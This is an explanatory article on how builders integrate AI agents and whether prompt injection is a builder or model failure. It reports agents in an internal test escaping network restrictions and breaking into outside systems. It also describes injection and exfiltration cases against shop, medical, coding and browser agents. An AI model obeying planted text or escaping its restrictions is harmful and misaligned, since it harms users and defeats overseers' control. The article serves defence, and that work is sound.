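# Integration Mistakes by Application Builders and the Security of AI Agents

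## How an agent application is built and which security decisions fall to its builder

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps, together with the software around it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, sort mail and search documents. The model only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary program code does everything else, from fetching a web page to paying out money. The application builder is the person or firm that writes this code, connecting the model to tools, data and users.

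Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for an attack in which text makes a model depart from its builder's intent. When such an attack does damage, one can blame the model for following the text, or the code for giving the text too much authority and the model too much power. People disagree about how much of agents' insecurity comes from the code, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which decisions a builder makes.

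A support agent for an online shop, for example, reads product pages and customer reviews, looks up orders, issues refunds and shows its answers in a browser. A customer might write that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, ask whether other buyers had the same problem, and ask for a refund.

### The four parties

Four parties share responsibility for what happens next. The model provider trains the model and offers it to other firms through a programming interface, or API. The SDK maker supplies the software development kit, or framework, a library that the builder uses to call the model and define its tools. The application builder writes the agent. The organisation that deploys the agent, here the shop, connects it to its own accounts, chooses its settings and answers to the customers. One firm can have several of these roles. OpenAI, the provider of the GPT models, also publishes an SDK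 for agents, and a shop with its own programmers is both builder and deployer. A shop that rents its support agent from a vendor may never see the vendor's instructions to the model.

In OpenAI's account, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. This scheme has no separate role for the SDK maker or the deploying organisation. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI leaves much of the judgement to the builder, asking its API customers to consider for themselves whether the model is fit for their purpose and to test it on a wide range of inputs.

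### Which role each text gets

The builder's code sends the complaint about the kettle to the model as part of a conversation, a list of messages that each have a role. The role signals how much authority the message carries. OpenAI (2025) defines five roles in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the application builder, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program that the model has called. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "system" for the builder's instructions. In the shop, the builder's code puts the refund policy in the developer message and the complaint in the user message.

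When instructions conflict, the one with more authority wins. OpenAI's order starts with fixed rules that nobody can override, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then weak defaults. Tool messages, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some, so the model should treat any command inside them as information. Providers train their models to respect this ordering, known as the instruction hierarchy, although OpenAI's *Prompt injections* calls robustness to prompt injection a "hard, open problem". OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still warns that its production models do not fully follow the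 Spec.

The hierarchy depends on correct labels, which the application sets. OpenAI lets builders send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model produced. The model cannot independently check whether the builder wrote a developer message or copied it from a stranger.

The choice is easy for the customer's complaint but harder for the reviews. To say whether other buyers had cracked lids, the agent needs several dozen reviews by people the shop does not know. The easiest option for the builder is to paste them into the developer message as one long string with the product description and the refund policy. A sentence in a review then has the same authority as the shop's own text. This is role misassignment, which means placing untrusted text under a role with more authority than its source deserves. The builder could instead let the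 model request the reviews through a tool and return them in a tool message.

Providers give different advice on this point, which matters to builders who switch between them. Anthropic, in *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, tells builders to put third-party content only in tool results, never in system prompts or plain user text. It also recommends wrapping that content in JSON, a data format with strict rules for marking where a string begins and ends, so that an attacker cannot end the quotation early and add text that appears to be outside it. OpenAI accepts untrusted text in any message as long as the builder marks it, preferably with a special block for such text "when available" and otherwise with JSON, XML or a similar format. Putting reviews in JSON inside the builder's own instructions would therefore follow OpenAI's advice but violate Anthropic's.

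Anthropic distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the adversary is. In direct injection, the adversary is the user, such as a customer who types something meant to make the agent break the refund policy. In indirect injection, the user is honest and the hostile text is in content that the agent retrieves. For example, a reviewer could plant an instruction in a review of the kettle, and the agent would then retrieve it whenever a customer asked about kettles. An indirect attacker can therefore reach other people's sessions and whatever those people are allowed to see and do, while a direct attacker works only within their own session.

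A useful agent has to follow some of the instructions in the text it retrieves. If the product page includes a rule that claims for broken kettles need a photograph, the shop wants the agent to act on it. OpenAI gives the similar example of a coding assistant, which should follow the README file of the project it works on, and says that users may implicitly delegate authority to such files. Many shop sites put the product description and the reviews on the same page, so a tool that fetches the whole page returns the shop's rules and strangers' remarks in one block. The builder can split this into two tools, one for the description and one for the reviews, and describe each truthfully, since OpenAI asks builders to tell the model enough about a tool to judge how far to trust it.

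Even a single passage can mix instructions the model should follow with ones it should not. In another of OpenAI's examples, a builder quotes a customer's saved preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The preferences tell the model to end each reply with a set phrase of thanks and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the model should refuse but still end its reply with the thanks.

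### Which tools exist, and with whose credentials

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, such as updating a record or sending a message. The shop's agent needs both. With a typical SDK, the builder writes an ordinary function, marks it as a tool and describes what it does. The model can then produce a message addressed to that tool, with arguments such as an order number. The application runs the function and appends the result to the conversation as a tool message, and the model runs again. The cycle repeats until the model signals that its turn is over.

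The builder's function, not the model, connects to the order database, and it needs an account to log in. The quick solution is to give the agent a single account with access to all orders and the payment system, and to use that account for every customer's request. Security engineers have known the danger in this arrangement for decades. They call it the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

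The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts what he called "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

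Hardy then found it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff granted the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. He concluded that the compiler drew its authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

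The security firm Quarkslab reproduced the problem in a medical assistant whose language model passes a patient number to a tool, which returns that patient's record. Logged in as one patient, the testers asked for another patient's record and received it. They then added a sentence to the builder's instructions that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient. The direct request now failed, but an instruction hidden in a document they gave the assistant to read still retrieved the record. Finally, they changed the tool to compare the requested number with the one in the login session. The hidden instruction then failed too, even with the original, weaker instructions to the model.

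Quarkslab made the application vulnerable on purpose and ran it on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so the demonstration does not show how often the attack would succeed against a current model. The repair is still relevant because it works the same way with any model. Quarkslab also offers a shorter version, in which the tool reads the patient number from the session instead of taking it as an argument. This comes close to Hardy's capability, because the model cannot name a record that the user has no right to see.

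The shop's order look-up can work this way, running on the customer's authority, because she has a right to see her own order. A refund has to run on the shop's authority, because she has no right to pay herself out of the shop's account. When the agent issues a refund at her request, it is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The builder therefore has to write the conditions for a refund into the tool: the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the sum does not exceed the price paid, nobody has refunded the order before, and the money goes back to the original card.

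These choices follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the access its task needs. Any access beyond that is an overbroad permission. In the shop's case, the look-up tool can read orders but not alter them, and the agent has no general-purpose tool for querying the database. Anthropic recommends narrow permissions so that a successful injection does little damage. OpenAI applies the same principle to what it calls an agent's scope of autonomy, and suggests recording the allowed tools, a maximum cost and a time limit. It also warns, based on experience with other software, that if the scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they get into the habit of confirming everything.

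### What the code checks before a tool runs

Suppose the model has read the reviews and produces a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. The builder can have the application run the call immediately or check it first.

The guide *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) describes a support assistant similar to the shop's. A member of staff asks it to summarise a customer's ticket. Before the model reads the ticket, the application fixes who the user is, which ticket the task concerns and where the summary may go. If the ticket contains a request to send an email and the model tries to comply, the attempt fails because the task does not include sending email. The application also checks access against that staff member's rights and ignores any broader rights that a shared agent account might hold.

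The Taiwanese developer blog post *模型只能提案，不能替自己授權* (roughly, "the model can only propose, it cannot authorise itself") by Eric (2026) describes a subtler mistake, which is to trust a model's reply because it is well-formed. Such a reply may name an administrator as the user and mark access as allowed, but the parser that reads it can confirm only its format. Neither author measures how well the advice works, but on this point it is hardly controversial, since web programmers have long had to treat data from a browser as untrusted.

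Another kind of check happens earlier, when the tool result arrives. Anthropic suggests having a small, cheap model check the result for instructions aimed at the agent, and withholding the result if it finds any. The shop would screen its reviews this way. The screen can miss instructions because it also relies on a model reading the hostile text. Checking that the logged-in customer owns the order avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of that text.

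A shop that wants a firm ceiling on refunds needs to set it in the tool's code, though builders may also be tempted to leave the caution to the main model. OpenAI wants its models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to ask before costly steps. The October 2026 revision moved this rule from the level that nobody can override to the level of user defaults. Mowshowitz regrets the move but passes on an assessment that it changes nothing in practice.

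### How the answer reaches the customer

The model's final answer goes to the customer's browser, which runs scripts, loads images and creates links wherever it finds the right markup. If the model quotes a review that contains markup and the builder inserts the answer into the page unchanged, the customer's browser may run a script that a stranger wrote.

The defence is output encoding, which means converting or filtering model output so that the receiving program treats it as data, not as code or active content. For a web page, this means swapping the characters that open a tag for codes that display as the same characters. The right conversion depends on the receiving program, so text made safe for a web page may still be unsafe in a database query or on a command line.

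Most builders want formatted answers, with lists and links, so they cannot encode everything and need a converter that keeps harmless elements and drops the rest. Links and images still need extra care, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the server, and browsers usually load images without a click. OpenAI describes a web page that instructs visiting language models to add a certain link to their answers, and notes that a more elaborate version might get a model to leak information about the user. OpenAI says the model should leave the link out. The shop's builder can also restrict which sites links and images may point to, so that security depends much less on the model's behavior.

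### What counts as an integration mistake

An integration mistake is an insecure choice in the software around the model that the builder could have made differently with the means available. This definition excludes some failures. If the builder returns the reviews in a properly labelled tool message and the model still follows a planted instruction, the labelling was not at fault. If the shop's staff connect an administrator's account to an agent designed for a restricted one, the deploying organisation made the error. A builder also cannot use a block for untrusted text that the SDK does not offer, but could have encoded the text as JSON instead.

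Three of the choices in the shop clearly meet the definition: pasting reviews into the developer message, looking up an order without checking whose it is, and inserting the agent's answer into the page unencoded. Each had a secure alternative that would have taken modest work and left the agent just as useful.

Refunds do not pass that last test as easily. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", and says any system that has all three is vulnerable to data theft. He notes that the trifecta covers only theft, and welcomes the Agents Rule of Two because it also considers whether an agent can change state. Under that rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change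 state or communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three because the shop bought it to read strangers' reviews, see customers' orders and pay out money.

The builder could still have withheld the reviews from the agent, but then the agent could not tell the customer about other cracked lids. A human could approve each refund, but this would take up staff time that the agent was meant to save. One agent could read reviews while a second, which never sees them, handles refunds. This keeps most of the product but takes more work, and a summary passed from the first agent to the second can still contain the planted text. Or the shop could cap automatic refunds at fifty dollars and accept the losses, as it may already do when its human clerks believe a customer's false claim about a lid.

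Suppose the shop chooses the cap, and a planted review leads the agent to refund forty dollars for an undamaged kettle. The order belonged to the customer and the refund was within the limit, so every check in the code passed. One investigator could record an integration mistake, because the builder might have kept the reviews away from the refund tool. Another could record a failure of the model, which followed text it should have ignored, and the shop might treat the refund as an ordinary cost of business. Any count of integration mistakes therefore depends on how such cases are classified. If every capability that a builder could have left out counts as a mistake, nearly all agent incidents will be the builder's fault, including those in which the agent did only what the customer was promised it could do.

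## The view that integration mistakes are the main cause

Some security engineers think integration mistakes are the main cause of insecure agents, or at least the main cause that anyone knows how to fix. In the case of the forty-dollar refund, they would say that whoever connected the model to the payment system is responsible for the payments, because anyone who builds on a language model knows that hostile text can steer it.

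### From text to harm

The argument starts from how little a model does by itself. Rich Harang, a security architect at the chip maker NVIDIA, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference called *Practical LLM Security*. Harang (2024) described language models as nothing but "next token predictors". A token is a word or part of one. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the software stops it. Nothing in this loop can open a file or move money. Harang even classed jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disobey its instructions, as "still not a security issue", "unless you really squint hard".

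The harms that concern security engineers require a program that acts on the model's text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) contrasts a model that only outputs text, which may misinform people, with an application that gives the same model access to files, email or a terminal. The same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Harang described adding such capabilities as "where the trouble starts."

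This step is sound for data theft and unauthorised actions, though it leaves out harm to people who read bad advice. It also understates what the product is designed to do, since providers train their models to write tool calls and expect builders to run them.

The builder decides which tools exist, whose credentials they use and what the code checks before they run. Harang therefore advised builders to treat anyone who can get text into the prompt as an attacker who controls the model's output. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), researchers compare the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email or install malicious code. A good operating system stays secure even when a user makes these mistakes, and the researchers want an agent's protections to hold even when an attacker has completely taken over the model.

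The fullest academic version of this view is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups. They propose putting a reference monitor between the model and the world, which is code that intercepts every action the model requests and permits or refuses it under an explicit policy. The ownership check that Quarkslab added to its medical assistant was a small example, and it worked regardless of what the model had read. Such rules also improve predictably. If a builder narrows the set of permitted actions, a correctly working monitor will still refuse everything it refused before, which is not guaranteed when a model is replaced with a new version.

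As evidence, the researchers examined eleven published attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agents Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They matched each attack to the security principles that the product had violated. In at least six cases the product violated least privilege, and in all eleven it violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data must not reach unauthorized places. Four of the attacks hit products from companies that train their own models, so expertise in models evidently does not prevent mistakes in the software around them.

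One of those four was Claude Code. Anthropic made it ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly left one such command on its list of commands that needed no approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through that command. This was clearly an integration mistake, since Anthropic could have closed the gap by changing the list.

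The attack on ChatGPT's memory feature is a less clear case. Text from an untrusted document or website got into the store where ChatGPT keeps a user's preferences, and from then on the application leaked the user's conversations. The researchers say the principles are well understood but hard to apply, because the right policy depends on the task and changes as the user works. They also list information flow through models as an open research problem. A model mixes everything it reads, so a cautious system has to give each output the labels of all its inputs, and soon every piece of data carries every label.

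All eleven attacks, then, involved a principle that nobody yet has a general way to enforce for agents. Narrower fixes were available for some, as with Claude Code's list. But the analysis cannot show that an avoidable mistake was behind every attack, and the researchers say only that the principles could have prevented the attacks "if realized".

### NVIDIA's argument about CVEs

In September 2025 NVIDIA applied the same reasoning to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. This public catalogue gives each known software flaw an identifier, also called a CVE, so that vendors and defenders know they are discussing the same flaw. People had begun to propose CVEs for AI models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argued that models should almost never get one.

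NVIDIA used a definition it attributed to CVE policy, under which a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it breaks a product's guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. On this account, a model is a "parameterized mathematical system", a file of numbers that a framework loads. NVIDIA therefore placed the vulnerabilities in the surrounding code, which manages sessions, handles data and controls access.

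NVIDIA proposed deciding whether a model should get a CVE by asking whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether an identifier would help users repair it. It answered no to both in almost all cases. When a hostile prompt gets past a model's controls, the model has applied its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the query. A CVE for the model would only restate that all models are open to such attacks, whereas CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". NVIDIA allowed one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that it misbehaves on a hidden trigger, because the fault is then in a specific file that people can identify and replace.

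NVIDIA's analogy was blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents bit by bit through an application that passes on unsafe queries. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Databases give programmers a reliable way to send commands separately from data, so a programmer who ignores it has plainly made a mistake, but models offer nothing equivalent. Harang conceded that models have no intrinsic separation between "control and data" and that prompt injection naturally follows. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the mixing of data and instructions in natural language the root cause. Even if the shop's builder puts every review in a properly labelled tool message, the model may still follow an instruction in one of them.

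The CVE Program's definition is also wider than NVIDIA's paraphrase. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect eleven months after NVIDIA's article, cover "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and they do not require a guarantee. A provider that publishes an instruction hierarchy has arguably stated such a policy, and a model that follows instructions in a planted review violates it. The rules also bar the organisations that assign CVEs from deciding a case solely on the basis that the technology is AI.

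Other parts of the rules favour NVIDIA. Under them, getting past an "inherently imperfect" safeguard should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a provider could fairly describe its model's trained resistance to prompt injection as inherently imperfect.

The most useful CVE rule for this dispute covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If it can't, all the affected products share a single CVE. An order look-up like the shop's can be built securely, because the tool can check who has logged in, so the fault belongs to the application. It is unclear whether today's models can be used securely in an agent that reads strangers' reviews and also pays refunds. Under the rules, assigners who are uncertain are supposed to give each application its own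 CVE, which records the vulnerability against the builder even though the model may be at fault.

The people who run the catalogues of security flaws mostly share NVIDIA's view. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that a working group on AI found most issues "in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves", but the minutes give no figures. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion catalogue that lists types of flaw, attributes prompt injection to applications that do not distinguish trusted from untrusted input.

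These judgements are informed, but the catalogue they produce cannot serve as independent evidence for them. If everyone followed NVIDIA's proposal, a model that obeyed every planted instruction would get no CVE, because NVIDIA treats susceptibility to hostile input as a statistical behavior for applications to manage. The catalogue would contain almost no faults in models, however badly models behaved. What the records actually contain is a separate matter, but even an unbiased count would have limits, because CVE was never meant to apportion blame. At a forum of the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security stressed that CVE is a naming program and that its total volume is a poor measure of risk.

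### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA has better evidence from its AI Red Team, which attacks applications before release to find their weaknesses. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* reports that the team has assessed dozens of AI-powered applications, and describes the three most significant findings.

One mistake is that applications execute code written by the model without isolating it properly. Developers often start by letting the model write code to draw a chart, then extend this to calculations or database queries. An attacker who can influence the model can then run commands on the application's machine. NVIDIA recommends that the application determine which operation the model's output calls for and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. If the application must run generated code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the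 code cannot reach anything else.

Another problem concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The team often found that users could read documents they had no right to see. Sometimes the permissions were already wrong at the source. In other cases the application had copied the documents using an account with access to everything, or was slow to pick up changes in permissions. The team also found stores that too many people could write to. If the store includes a user's email, anyone who can email that user can get text into the model's prompt.

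The remaining finding is that applications display links and images from model output as active content. This can leak data through web addresses, the same risk that the shop's customers faced. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicised this problem in mid-2023, and the team still finds it. NVIDIA recommends limiting images to approved sites and showing users the full address of a link.

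The findings support the view that builders are at fault. The last finding supports it most strongly, because builders have had a public warning and a simple remedy for years. It is hard to tell how far the findings support this view, because the post does not give the number of applications that had each flaw or the number that had none. "Most significant" may refer to the damage a flaw could do rather than how common it is. The team also writes for developers, so it naturally reports what developers can change. A model's tendency to follow planted text appears in all three findings, but only as a condition that the application should have allowed for.

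NVIDIA also admits that one of the problems is hard to fix. Restricting who can write to a document store often damages the application, since a tool that summarises a day's email has to read email from outsiders. NVIDIA suggests keeping external messages in a separate source, or letting users choose which documents to search, and says these measures may limit the harm. Harang made a running joke of this difficulty, following one case study after another with "Unfortunately, this is just how RAG works", or a variation for guardrails or markdown. He began the same line but took it back ("Just kidding, this is an easy one") when he reached applications that store private conversations in their logs.

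### Preventing harm and causing it

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang are sympathetic to this view but do not fully adopt it. They write that many failures come from familiar problems such as excessive privilege and weak input validation, and that developers make things worse by relying on the model's judgement to enforce boundaries that should be built into the architecture. But they reject both "model fatalism", the belief that nobody can secure language models because prompt injection has no perfect solution inside the model, and "model optimism", the belief that better training or a stronger system prompt will secure the application. They want more robust models inside applications that limit what any model can do.

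They also argue that risk belongs to a deployment and not to a model, and describe a deployment as

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H),

where M is the model, C the code that assembles its prompt, D the data it can reach, T its tools, A the authority it holds and H the human oversight. The builder or deployer chooses nearly everything on this list, including which model to use. That sounds like support for blaming the integration, but a list of components cannot show how much each contributes. The survey organises the literature and does not count failures. Its statement that tools and authority often predict risk better than model size is a judgement, not a measurement.

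Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, come closer to measuring the model's role. They built one deliberately insecure web application and tried five attack scenarios on it with seven models. They agree with NVIDIA that the model usually does not create the underlying flaw, but they found that models differed substantially in how easily an attacker could exploit the same flaw. This undermines NVIDIA's claim that susceptibility is merely a property of models as a class. Because the application was insecure throughout, the experiment cannot show whether the flaw or the model matters more in ordinary products.

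When two causes work together like this, removing either one may prevent the harm, as with the forty-dollar refund. If builders are to blame for every incident they could have prevented, then by the same test providers are to blame for every prompt injection that a perfect model would have resisted. Saying that the builder caused the harm therefore also requires a standard for what the builder should have done. Under any reasonable standard, a builder is at fault for running generated code without a sandbox, but not for letting an email assistant read email.

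Without such a standard, the view cannot be refuted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in OpenAI's internal tests, in which some of the models' safeguards were switched off. The agents got around their network restrictions through a shared software service and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, with no outside attacker directing them. The researchers trace the escape to the shared service, which made unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf. This was a gap, and closing it would have helped. But every escape reveals a gap in the barrier, so the same explanation would be available no matter how hard the model had worked to find one.

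The argument is much stronger as advice about where to start repairs. NVIDIA wants CVEs to go "where they drive real remediation", and a builder can add an ownership check in an afternoon but cannot retrain a provider's model. The advice stops helping once the builder has made the available repairs. With the shop's checks and fifty-dollar cap in place, the number of bad refunds depends largely on how often the model follows instructions in a planted review, and the builder can do little about that except choose a different model.

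## The view that the model is the weak part and should be hardened

A builder who has added every available check still has to choose a model, and that choice can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. Builders cannot close the gap between models by editing their own code. In a 2026 test of planted instructions, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 1% of the time against one current model and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of its competitors.

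People who want to harden the model argue that models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so even careful builders ship vulnerable agents. They also argue that hardening a model protects every application that calls it, including those whose builders have never heard of prompt injection, while fixing one application's document store protects only that application.

### Instructions and data

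In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known statement of the premise, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director there who signs as David C. It argues that the comparison with SQL injection, which NVIDIA had also drawn, is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, sending the command with placeholders and supplying the values separately. A model has no equivalent, because it receives the builder's instructions and text from third parties as one sequence of tokens. Even the role labels are tokens that the model has learned to follow. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate.

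David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Hardy could repair his compiler with capabilities, but nobody has found an equivalent that works inside a model.

This supports the hardeners' view that the model is the weak part, but not their proposal to harden it. David C regards training models to prefer instructions over data as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and tells builders to rely mainly on limits outside the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool. Hardeners have to show by measurement that training can make that risk acceptably small.

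People who hold this view answer the comparison with databases by arguing that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough, since a useful agent has to obey some of the text it retrieves. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) consider a document containing a request to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should only summarise the request, but if the user has told it to follow the document's instructions, it should send the report. Something has to judge what the user wanted, and the model is better placed to do that than a fixed rule in the builder's code.

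### Expert builders and the attacks of July 2026

If careful builders also ship vulnerable agents, we should expect the companies that know most about models to do so too. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

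The firm Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in the browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Anthropic's extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge the click. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had switched on a mode in which the assistant acts without asking.

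Constantin thinks the same flaw underlies all four attacks. The Claude for Chrome case shows that expert builders fail, but the weak part was Anthropic's integration, not the model. Browsers mark clicks generated by scripts, so Anthropic could have checked for them but didn't. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have received what looked like a request from its own user.

The case is good evidence against relying on every builder to be careful, since Anthropic had also left a dangerous command on Claude Code's approved list. But it supports hardening the model less than it first appears to, because model training would not have supplied the missing check in either product.

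### How hardening works

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training in 2024, using examples in which text with different levels of authority either agreed or conflicted. Where the instructions agreed, they split one request across several levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. They trained it to answer conflicting instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Both kinds of example are necessary, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore everything in a tool result, including the shop's rule about photographs of broken kettles. The method depends on correct labels, so a builder who pastes reviews into the developer message undoes much of its benefit.

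Preference training uses pairs of answers. In SecAlign, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, each example has a prompt x containing an injected instruction, a good answer g that does the legitimate task, and a bad answer b that obeys the injection. Training reduces the quantity

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(g|x) / π₀(g|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant setting the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. L falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the good answer and never shows the model the bad answer it should avoid.

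Both methods can fail on attacks that differ from the training examples. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with more varied data and explicit reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 write injected instructions, some close to the application's subject so that the model could not rely on a change of topic to detect them. They placed these instructions in the user's text, in retrieved data, or in both, or presented them alone. They then trained models to list every instruction in the context and judge each one against the system prompt before deciding which to follow. The training set also included harmless prompts to keep the models from refusing too much.

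On four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the method resisted 92.5% of attempts to change the application's behavior, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful output, with no loss of usefulness. Older methods did much worse in the same tests. However, about one in thirteen attempts to change the application's behavior still worked, and most commercial agents use far larger models.

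Adversarial training replaces the fixed set of examples with an automated attacker, usually another language model, that writes injections and receives a reward whenever the target follows one. The provider adds the successful attacks to the target's training data, trains it to resist them, and runs the attacker again. The attacker can search for weaknesses at a scale that human testers cannot match. But it searches only the scenarios it has, and only in the ways its own training encourages, so the target may remain open to an attack that a person would think of.

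### How often attacks succeed now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the most detailed recent results. One set comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and US used these competitions to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios in which an agent might leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the model under test.

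| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another company. Results also varied by type of agent. After fifteen attempts on Fable 5.1, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the agent controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases where it called tools, as the shop's support agent does.

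The comparison is informative but not perfectly even. Anthropic had Gray Swan test the Claude models without special protection against prompt injection, but with the classifiers that block dangerous cyber and biology requests. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. This doesn't seem to have made Fable 5.1 look more secure than it is, since attacks succeeded about as rarely against it as against Opus 4.8. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may have had extra safeguards.

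Anthropic also excluded models that contestants had attacked directly in the competitions, because the attacks fit those models too closely. Excluding them is fair when ranking models, but someone who writes an attack for one particular model will succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Scores on the benchmark also depend on its contents at the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts as 2.0%, compared with 4.8% in the September card. The model was the same, but Anthropic's report had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

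Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe this as a general problem. They classified injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the text is visible to the user, whether it waits for a condition, and whether it alters the agent's memory. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of the possibilities, and all nine together left 13% of the pairings between categories untested. When the researchers varied forty existing test cases to fill such gaps, some attacks that had originally failed succeeded. A 1% success rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and a builder whose agent keeps a long-term memory may face quite different ones.

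Adaptive tests are harder to pass. Researchers have broken most of the published defences they designed attacks against, including several with reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks according to how models respond. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's June results, put the success rate of adaptive attacks at 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every type of prompt-injection test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 throughout, but also reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

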